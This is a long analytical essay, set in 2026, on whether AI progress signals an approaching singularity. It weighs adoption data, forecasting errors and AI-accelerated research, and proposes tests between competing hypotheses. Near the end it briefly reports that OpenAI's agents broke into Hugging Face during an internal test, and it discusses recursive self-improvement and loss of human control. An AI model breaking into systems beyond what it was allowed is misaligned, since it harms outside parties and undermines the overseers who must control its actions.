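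Regulation and coordination problems can hold back a technology long after everyone agrees it is better. In their reply to critics, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also note that competition can cancel out the gains from a technology. For example, if the lawyers on both sides of a dispute use AI to write twice as much, neither client is better off.

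People can remove some of these obstacles. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will study how to remove them, for example by testing drugs faster. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are already safer than human drivers. If governments and firms follow their advice, AI could spread faster even without better models. Their own proposals therefore make the forty years electricity took less useful as a forecast for AI.

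### The superintelligence that can't drive

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the machines themselves still fall short. When Elon Musk announced on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun disputed this, replying that there was still no car that could drive itself without help in all conditions (level 5). He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training.

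NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* quotes objections from two users. One pointed out that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This weakens the comparison with 20 hours, but it doesn't answer LeCun's question of why so much data hasn't given cars the same background knowledge. The other wrote that self-driving taxis with superhuman skills already carry passengers, so it hardly matters whether they count as level 5. That is a fair reply for somebody in a city that has those taxis, but not for somebody on a snowy road outside the area they serve.

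LeCun made the same argument in Davos in January, saying that AI can pass the bar exam but doesn't really deal with the real world (Fortune, 2026). By then he had left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He believes language models are not the route to human-level AI, so his company stands to gain if investors agree with him, as Musk's does if they disagree.

His reply is effective against Musk's claim, because an intelligence that surpasses people in general ought to be able to drive. It is weaker as evidence against a pre-singularity phase, because I. J. Good's feedback loop needs a machine that can design better machines, and such a machine could still be unable to drive. But LeCun's point helps explain why everyday life looks much the same. People spend much of the day cooking, cleaning, travelling and looking after one another, and a model that works only with text and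 code can't do these things for them.

If LeCun is right, a new method that gave robots a child's grasp of the physical world could remove the main obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation implies that a good household robot would still take many years to become affordable, safe and common.

### What has changed, and what hasn't

ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, has about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one person in seven. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new ability to everybody at once, yet people may seldom use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that products matter as well as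 models, but it also shows that one product change can sometimes remove a barrier very quickly.

They were less convincing about ChatGPT's popularity. In 2025 they played down a famous chart of its growth to 100 million users in two months, because ChatGPT had apparently taken another year to reach 200 million. Its audience has since grown about sixfold, so the early slowdown did not predict its later growth.

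Time spent is a better measure of AI use than the number of users. In his World Bank talk, Narayanan reported that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. He put the resulting rise in labour productivity at 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Dividing the second range by the first gives a productivity gain of about 25% for each hour with AI. This large gain for users adds little to the productivity of the whole economy while AI accounts for so few hours. These figures date from 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks, and the share of hours is probably higher now.

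The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to figures cited in August by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. Both figures come from the same US Census Bureau question. If the share kept growing by the same percentage each month, it would double in about 28 months. The length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled about every 110 days. At that pace, it would double between seven and eight times in those 28 months.

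Large companies are expanding their use of AI agents, though they are not obviously earning more from it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40% of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting that AI had any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%. The effect could have grown at the firms that reported one, and firms that adopted agents recently have had little time to profit from them. But if agents brought quick and reliable profits, the share of firms reporting an effect should have begun to rise.

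Most people spend their days much as they did before chatbots. In the American Time Use Survey for 2024, people aged 15 and over had about 5.1 hours of leisure a day, including 2.6 hours of television, compared with 5.2 and 2.8 hours in 2019. The biggest change was in where people worked. On days when they worked, 33% of employed people did at least some of their work at home, up from 24% in 2019, and the pandemic explains that increase better than AI does.

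The survey has two weaknesses as a test. The 2024 data are too old to reflect the models of 2026, and the survey records what people do but not the tools they use. An office worker who spends the afternoon supervising AI agents is still recorded as "working", so time use can stay the same while the work itself changes completely. Even so, the survey would have picked up changes like those Robert Gordon describes from before 1970, when running water and household appliances eliminated hours of daily labour.

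The averages also hide people whose routines have already changed. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told an audience of AI researchers that they had faced the question of how to adapt before the lawyers and journalists he and Kapoor had been advising. If programmers and mathematicians are early examples of what will happen to everybody, their working lives are a better guide to the future than the national average. They may instead be exceptions, because computers can check much of their work automatically.

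### When will half of firms use AI?

Two measurements of firm adoption are enough to project when the share will reach 50%, but the date depends on the assumed pattern of growth. The simplest assumption is that the share keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, in which case it would take another 56 months to climb from 22% to 50%.

A logistic, or S-shaped, curve describes adoption when firms copy one another. Adoption speeds up as there are more users to copy, then slows as fewer firms are left to persuade. On such a curve, the odds (the share of firms using AI divided by the share not using it) grow at a constant percentage rate. The odds rose about 28% in eight months, from 0.220 to 0.282. At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI after about another 40 months, when the odds reach 1.

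| Assumption | Half of US firms use AI by |
|---|---|
| The share rises by the same amount each month | March 2031 |
| Firms copy one another, and all of them eventually adopt AI | End of 2029 |
| Firms copy one another, but only 60% ever adopt AI | April 2031 |

The third row shows how much the logistic date depends on the ceiling. If fewer than half of firms ever find a use for AI, the share never reaches 50%. Rounding also affects the straight line, which would reach 50% in March 2030 if the true figures were 17.5% and 22.5%, but not until November 2032 if they were 18.5% and 21.5%.

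Neither kind of curve describes a runaway process, because the percentage growth rate falls from the start on both. The 50% mark is also a poor measure of how much firms depend on AI, since a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements counts as much as a bank that has automated its back office.

### How gains shrink on the way to users

Software should be among the first industries where ordinary people notice AI, because AI is good at programming and an app costs almost nothing to copy. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied whether programmers' gains reached customers, and MIT Sloan reported their results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

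If coding activity and releases both start at 100, then at the top of the range activity rises to 280 and releases to 130, so each release involves more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra work may improve quality, and some may be code that nobody needed. Amdahl's law applies here too, since programmers still have to decide what to build and then test it.

The last step, from releases to downloads, depends on customers. People have limited time for apps, and releasing 30% more apps doesn't give them more. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of the benefit, because an existing app can get much better without anybody downloading it again. The results also fit an early stage in which programmers have learned to write more code but firms have not yet reorganised in response, like the factories that replaced only the steam engine.

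The pressure to adopt AI can grow faster than its benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that high prices and slow connections gave people years to learn about dial-up internet in the 1990s. A new AI ability reaches everybody's screen on the day of its release, and each person has to decide whether to use it. The two had dismissed the feeling that AI is arriving like a tsunami as a cognitive bias, but they now think this constant need to decide is a real reason for it. People can therefore feel overwhelmed by AI while still doing almost everything the old way.

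### How far the continuity argument reaches

*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like past technologies. The logic is sound, since a slow start can still be followed by sudden change. The critique is weaker against the claim that Narayanan and Kapoor now emphasise, that many steps separate a more capable model from a changed society. They admit that many readers find this claim almost tautological.

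A claim that weak is hard to refute because it rules out very little. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that people shouldn't doubt their view because of a major breakthrough or believe it because of a disappointing model. They did make one firmer prediction when the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI quickly becoming superintelligent, asked them what the world would look like in 2027. They replied that it would be much like 2025. With a month of 2026 left, that still looks right for most people's daily lives.

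Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for their argument. They claimed in their original essay that AI's impact would be slow even if developers could speed up progress in AI methods without limit. They explained in the 2025 guide that an AI system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But they conceded in a footnote that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that the framework holds "unless and until" something of that kind causes a break with the past, although he still didn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

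This concession limits what ordinary life can show about the singularity. A feedback loop inside a few AI companies could strengthen for years before it changed hospitals and kitchens. Narayanan and Kapoor explain well why those places change slowly, but their explanation isn't evidence for or against such a loop.

### Would anyone notice from inside?

People who think the singularity is near argue that life still feels ordinary because people quickly get used to each advance. In "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), Sam Altman wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon", though people still died of disease and robots did not yet walk the streets. He argued that people who were amazed that a computer could write a paragraph soon wonder when it will write a novel.

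The Week quotes a similar comparison by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which somebody falling into a black hole passes its event horizon, beyond which return is impossible, without noticing any change. Physicists agree that this is possible if the black hole is large enough. But a traveller drifting safely through empty space would also notice nothing. To tell which situation they were in, they would need to know the black hole's mass and their distance from it.

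A third explanation is that exponential growth can go unnoticed until late. If a technology's adoption doubles every year and will reach 100% of households in ten years, only 0.1% have it today. In five years about 3% will have it, and most people still won't have seen it. However, many technologies that reach 0.1% of households never spread further. Altman makes a related point when he writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". That view, like the "knee" of an exponential chart, is the same from every date.

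All three explanations could be correct. They show how a singularity could be near even though the supermarket looks the same as last year. They aren't evidence that one is near, because daily life would look just as ordinary if no singularity were coming.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% probability that the present is a pre-singularity phase, and that life would still look ordinary in 80% of such phases and 99% of other periods. Seeing ordinary life should lower their estimate from 20% to about 17%. If Altman and Bostrom persuade them that life would look ordinary 99% of the time in both cases, the estimate should stay at 20%. To raise it, Altman and Bostrom would have to show that ordinary life is *more* likely before a singularity than at other times, and neither has argued that.

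Altman's essay is more useful where it makes dated predictions. He expected 2026 to bring systems that could produce novel insights, and thought 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world. The mathematical results of 2026 fit the first prediction well. Useful robots would answer LeCun more directly, and people would be much more likely to notice them at home.

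## Is the future becoming harder to forecast?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about daily life has held up so far, but most forecasts of AI capabilities have been less accurate. Vinge thought that people approaching a singularity would find the future increasingly hard to foresee, and anyone can test this by comparing old forecasts with what happened. Next week is easier to predict than next decade, and eclipses are easier than elections, so the test should measure the size of the error in one field at one lead time, the interval between the forecast and the outcome.

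A field's forecast horizon is the longest lead time at which forecasts still beat a simple guess, such as no change or a continuation of the recent trend. For weather it is about 15 days, because the atmosphere is chaotic. In a pre-singularity phase, horizons should be shrinking.

### Bias and a shrinking horizon

Large errors alone don't show that a horizon is shrinking. The table contains three invented sets of forecasts, all made one year ahead. Each number is the outcome minus the forecast, so a plus sign means the forecast was too low.

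| Invented forecast | Ordinary errors | Bias | Shrinking horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +18 | +25 |
| 2 | −3 | +22 | −30 |
| 3 | +1 | +19 | +10 |
| 4 | −2 | +21 | −20 |
| 5 | +2 | +20 | +15 |
| Average error | 0 | +20 | 0 |
| Average size of error | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Average size after correcting for bias | 2 | 1.2 | 20 |

The biased forecasters are always about 20 points too low. Once they notice, they can add 20 points to their next forecast and expect to miss by about one. The forecasters in the last column miss by just as much on average, but no adjustment helps them, because their next error could go either way. If a guess of "no change" misses by 15 points on average, the biased forecasters beat it after correcting themselves, but the others don't, so the others' horizon has shrunk to less than a year.

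Statisticians separate the two parts of the error like this:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

This gives 400 + 2 for the biased forecasters and 0 + 450 for those with the shrinking horizon. A correction removes only the first term, the squared average. It also works only while the bias stays the same. In an accelerating field, forecasters who add 20 points this year may need to add 40 next year.

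A forecasting horizon can also get shorter in days without any loss of skill. If forecasters can predict AI time horizons two doublings ahead, they can see 392 days ahead at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, but only 220 days ahead at the recent rate of one every 110 days. Anyone planning a law or a factory would lose nearly half their warning time.

### Too slow about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier contests. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

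Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, but the superforecasters had also given probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models achieved on three other tests. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000. They aren't independent, because better language models raise all the scores together, but the chance of all four still can't exceed the 2.3% that the superforecasters gave the least likely one.

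Later forecasts had shorter lead times. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The last two rows of the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of experts.

| Forecast made | Subject | Median forecast | Outcome |
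|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | FrontierMath (mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Around the start of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Around the start of 2025 | Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Around the start of 2025 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Around the start of 2025 | Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |
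| November–December 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| April–May 2026 | Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | At least 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The 2025 survey is the best evidence that the forecasting horizon for AI had not shrunk sharply. The median forecast made one year ahead was nearly exact on one of these three tests, too high on another and too low on the third. But the respondents were unusually interested in AI, so their results can't be compared directly with those of the institute's broader panel.

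The panel's experts had not expected a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard until the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 achieved it soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. A reader commented on the article that the test had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved three, which makes the jump look smaller.

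The time-horizon forecast shows how a bias can arise. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model's horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implied a doubling every 216 days, close to the average since 2019 but much slower than the recent trend. Doubling every 4.2 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated in May, would give about six hours by the same date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that an early version of Claude Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

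Most forecasts for 2026 can't be graded until the year is over, but Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, scored a selection in October in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic, AI researchers were somewhat less so, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had also joined the institute's panel, and he expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

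Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Early in 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as trivial, although on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes, as one would expect if the problem was bias. Only his forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 now looks as if it may be too high.

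### The surprise in mathematics

Forecasters did worst on famous mathematical problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the seven Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, and the Riemann proof followed in November.

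Shorter lead times hardly helped forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem during the year. Anthropic knew its own models better than outsiders did, but according to ETV Bharat, in August it did not expect the methods Claude was using on the Riemann hypothesis to lead to a proof.

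Astral Codex Ten offers two explanations for such failures. First, AI abilities tend to rise together, so the many mistakes could all reflect a single one, underestimating progress between 2022 and 2026, and forecasters may do better from now on. Second, their usual method may suit AI badly. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust a little, which works poorly if a trend such as the growth in computing power keeps producing things without precedent.

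Both explanations describe bias, but they predict different errors in later forecasts. Forecasters who made a single mistake and learned from it should start to make modest errors in both directions, whereas those with a faulty method will keep underestimating the pace of change. Neither explanation predicts the large errors in both directions that a shrinking forecasting horizon would cause.

### Too fast, then too slow

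*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, at least at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario, which they had helped write, with events up to the end of 2025. They calculated a pace for each measurable prediction, where 1 means that progress was as fast as the scenario predicted, and found an overall pace of about 0.65. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months.

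*AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. It put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion, slightly below the actual $20 billion. The overall grade rises to a mean pace of 0.75 if each prediction, instead of each category, gets equal weight. In July the team used newer data to provisionally revise its own grade to about 0.75. Todd adds that the scenario described the course its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Progress slower than the scenario is therefore weaker evidence that they were too optimistic than progress slower than their median would be.

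Their later forecasts moved in the opposite direction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the team had changed its dates little and felt "somewhat more confident".

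METR's assessment of Anthropic upset those forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean in November that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI to replace even the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

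The two errors concern different things, although being too fast and then too slow resembles the last column of the invented table. The February grade covered test scores, revenue and similar measures, most of which anyone can check. The November estimate rests on METR's guess about how much of one company's acceleration came from AI. Some of the surprise was also avoidable. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, while the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year.

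There is still good reason to expect the dates of future events to become less predictable if AI starts to improve itself. Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change when an event happens. Researchers can't yet tell whether AI improving AI would be enough to sustain the acceleration, so even people who agree on what AI can do today may disagree widely on dates.

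On the forecasting site Metaculus, the date that users expected for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. This counts against the idea that everyone's dates are moving closer, but it doesn't yet show that the earlier forecast was wrong. Part of such a shift comes from the passage of time alone. If someone gives an event a 21% chance each year, their median forecast is about three years away. If a year passes without the event and their estimate stays the same, the median is still about three years away, so their forecast date has moved a year later even though they have learned nothing new about the technology.

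### What disagreement shows

Forecasts of more advanced AI differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered an AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such an AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median forecast is a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which implies an overall chance of about 20% by 2039. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

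These forecasts can't all be good guides to the same future. Such wide disagreement shows that people are ignorant now, but the forecasting horizon is shrinking only if that ignorance is growing. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation came from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and about half from disagreement between experts. If variation here means variance, the panel's combined range is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's. Anyone who relies on one expert's range will therefore be too confident, even if that expert reported their uncertainty honestly.

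Experts and superforecasters, two of the groups on the panel, have moved closer together on how important AI will be by 2040. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked members to rate that importance on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap roughly halved. Individuals may still disagree as much as before, but one would not expect the averages to converge if the future were becoming harder for everyone to forecast.

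### Forecasts outside AI

If the whole future were becoming harder to predict, forecasts in other fields should be getting worse too. In the 2022 tournament, they were often bad already. Individual participants failed to beat the two simple rules of assuming no change and extending the current trend. By that standard, they could usefully predict the answers to these questions less than about three years ahead. The test was hard, though, because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

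The forecasters were too optimistic about clean energy and carbon removal. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually removed. The same people underestimated how fast AI would advance, so their errors don't point to a general speed-up in technology.

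Economists have a much longer record. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, has collected quarterly forecasts for the American economy since 1968. In February 2020 its respondents expected output to grow at an annual rate of about 2% in the second quarter and unemployment to stay below 4%. Output instead fell at an annual rate of about 28%, and unemployment averaged 13%. Early in 2021 they expected consumer prices to rise a little over 2% during 2022, but prices rose about 7%. Late in 2022 they put the chance that output would fall early the next year at more than 40%, but it grew.

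These errors are huge and in both directions, but AI had little to do with them. The pandemic caused the first and, together with the war in Ukraine, much of the second. To find an effect of AI, researchers would have to compare errors at the same lead time in years without such shocks, and check whether forecasts worsened most for industries that use AI most.

The forecasting errors of 2026 don't supply that evidence. Economists' forecast of American job growth in November was about 92,000 too high, but the official estimate of monthly job growth has a margin of error of more than 100,000. Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Outside AI and AI companies' revenue, there is no good evidence that technology has shortened the forecast horizon.

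### When the forecaster is a machine

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours.

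AI forecasters have only recently begun to rival the best humans. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a team of Metaculus's best human forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and that professionals were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026. One projection was that AI would match superforecasters on a separate test, ForecastBench, around November 2026. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably done so, four months earlier than projected but well within the projection's margin of error.

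Better forecasters can predict further ahead. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in a 2015 study, cited in the Hindustan Times article, that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. If AI gives everyone that skill for a few dollars, people will be able to predict further ahead on ordinary questions, the opposite of Vinge's "opaque wall".

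So far the gain is clearest over short periods. The cup covers four months, and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such wins to exhibition results. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest lead times or about regular data series. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a reason to stress the limits of machines, but its description of what people can test quickly is fair.

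AI forecasters have also shared the human bias about AI, as their 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem shows. They may therefore improve forecasts of oil prices and elections long before they improve forecasts of future AI systems. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of several years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this.

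## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

It may take years to learn whether people or machines can forecast AI well over long periods. The competing views about a singularity are easier to test because they imply different figures for the next few years. The view that familiar patterns still hold covers two possibilities that could look quite different by 2030, so there are three hypotheses to compare.

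- The feedback hypothesis is that AI speeds up AI research, each improvement speeds it up further, and the rate of progress keeps rising. In the growth equation k·xᵖ, p is above 1.
- The steady-pace hypothesis is that better training methods, and perhaps help from AI, raised the rate of progress once or twice, and that it will now stay near its new level. k has gone up, but p is no higher than 1.
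- The boom hypothesis is that AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use but take decades to absorb, as they did with electricity. Heavy spending has inflated the recent rate of progress, so k will fall when spending stops growing.

All three are compatible with AI systems that prove famous theorems. They differ over what happens next to the rate of improvement.

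### Predictions for 2027, 2029 and 2031

Table cells with three figures give predictions for the end of 2027, 2029 and 2031. The boom column assumes that spending levels off during 2028. Some thresholds come from published figures, as noted in the last column. The others are proposals, and people could reasonably choose different ones before the results come in.

| Measure and latest value | Feedback | Steady pace | Boom | Basis |
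|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress compared with the pace without AI's help (about 1.7 times at Anthropic) | Above 2, 4, 10 | 1.5–2 throughout | Below 1.5 throughout | Anthropic uses 2 as its criterion; the rest are proposals |
| Yearly rise in the best public ECI score (14–16 points) | 25, 40, 60 | Between 15 and 29, with no trend | 14, 10, 8 | 8, 15 and 29 are past rates; the rest are proposals |
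| Yearly growth in US output per hour (2.1%) | 2–3%, 3–5%, above 5% | 2–3% throughout | 2%, 1.5%, 1.5% | 1.5% is the 2007–2019 average; the rest are proposals |
| Change in the ten-year real interest rate from today | +0.75, +2, +4.5 points | Within 0.75 points | Slightly up, then down | 0.75 and 4.5 match a 10% and a 50% chance of explosive growth in the earlier example; the rest are proposals |
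| Share of US firms using AI (22%) | 32%, 55%, 80% | 31–33%, 43–50%, 55–68% | 28%, 33%, 35% | The steady-pace figures extend Census data; the rest are proposals |
| Doublings of AI's time horizon while a law takes five years (17) | 20, 30, 60 | About 17 throughout | 14, 9, 9 | 9 and 17 use METR's doubling times; the rest are proposals |
| Size of errors in one-year AI forecasts, after correcting for bias | 1.5, 2, 3 times today's | Falls as forecasters learn | Rises once, when the boom ends, then falls | All are proposals |

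Most of these measures will do little to separate the hypotheses during 2027. Productivity growth of 2.2% would fit all three, and an adoption rate of 32% would fit two. Even a rise of 25 ECI points would be ambiguous, because it could come from the rest of the industry catching up with Anthropic's internal trend in one more step. A rise of 40 points in 2029 would be much harder to explain as another one-off gain.

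The best test of the boom hypothesis comes when spending slows, because a boom and a steady pace look much the same while spending keeps growing. If companies stop increasing their yearly chip purchases and their models keep improving as fast as before, money was not the main cause of the improvement.

### The order of the signs

If AI research is accelerating itself, AI companies should notice first. Their researchers work on computers and can use a new model on the day its training ends, without waiting for customers or regulators. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models, which contributed to METR's finding of faster progress, finished training between July and October 2026. Software and formal mathematics should change next, because computers can check the results. Revenue, investment and productivity should follow as firms buy the systems and reorganise around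 them, and homes, hospitals and streets should change last.

Investment has already risen ahead of the other signs, because companies build data centres in the hope of future profits. Revenue is a better sign, since customers are paying for something they can already use. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Anthropic's revenue had tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which is 81-fold growth at an annualised rate. But a company can grow by taking customers from its rivals. Todd therefore proposed watching whether Anthropic could keep growing about tenfold a year once it earned most of the industry's revenue. If it could, the whole industry would be accelerating.

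An ordinary technology would also spread from laboratories to firms and then to homes, so the order alone does not favour feedback. How long each step takes is more informative. The steps would take decades for an ordinary technology, while feedback should shorten at least the time between one AI capability and the next. If productivity surged without faster progress in the laboratories, that would point to the business cycle or to investment.

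Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that the gaps would stay long even if AI improved itself, though Narayanan has since qualified this. Faster progress inside laboratories would not refute that argument. But they also write, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, with no customer involved. This counts against the claim about risks, and it suggests that people may lose some control over AI well before it visibly affects productivity.

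### How much one observation should count

Bayes' rule updates the probability of each hypothesis by multiplying it by how likely the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results to total 100%. The table's starting probabilities are invented.

| | Feedback | Steady pace | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented starting point | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| After an observation that is equally likely under all three | 20% | 50% | 30% |
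| After an observation three times likelier under feedback than under either of the others | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| After a second observation of that strength | 69% | 19% | 12% |

Another record score on a benchmark belongs in the second row, because all three hypotheses predict it. In the third row, the odds of feedback against a steady pace triple from 2:5 to 6:5, and its odds against a boom triple from 2:3 to 2:1. The odds of a steady pace against a boom stay at 5:3, because the observation is equally likely under both.

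The last row is correct only if the second observation is independent of the first under each hypothesis. METR's assessment, Anthropic's automation index and its employees' reports of higher productivity all come from one company. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, all three would look impressive, so they should count for much less than three independent observations.

By the same rule, calm daily life could become stronger evidence. Suppose laboratories continue to make rapid gains for years. The following invented probabilities are the chances that most people's lives would still look ordinary after that, under the feedback hypothesis and under the other two combined.

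| Further years of laboratory gains | Chance of ordinary life under feedback | Chance under the others | Probability of feedback, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99% | 19% |
| One | 90% | 98% | 19% |
| Three | 60% | 95% | 14% |
| Five | 25% | 90% | 6% |

Ordinary life today barely changes the estimate, because even a strong feedback loop would have had little time to affect homes and hospitals. Five more years of ordinary life would be much stronger evidence against a loop that transforms society, which is the kind the estimate covers and a singularity requires. Feedback could still be accelerating inside the laboratories by then, but it would look increasingly like Vinge's glut of riches that society never properly absorbs.

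### False positives

A spending boom can look like feedback, because companies buy more chips and hire more people at the same time as they use more AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but thought that causes other than AI "likely played a large role" in late 2025. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring progress against growth in chips and staff as well as against time.

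Companies can also mistake a change in the type of work for an increase in its value. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, grants that this isn't an eightfold rise in research, but calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

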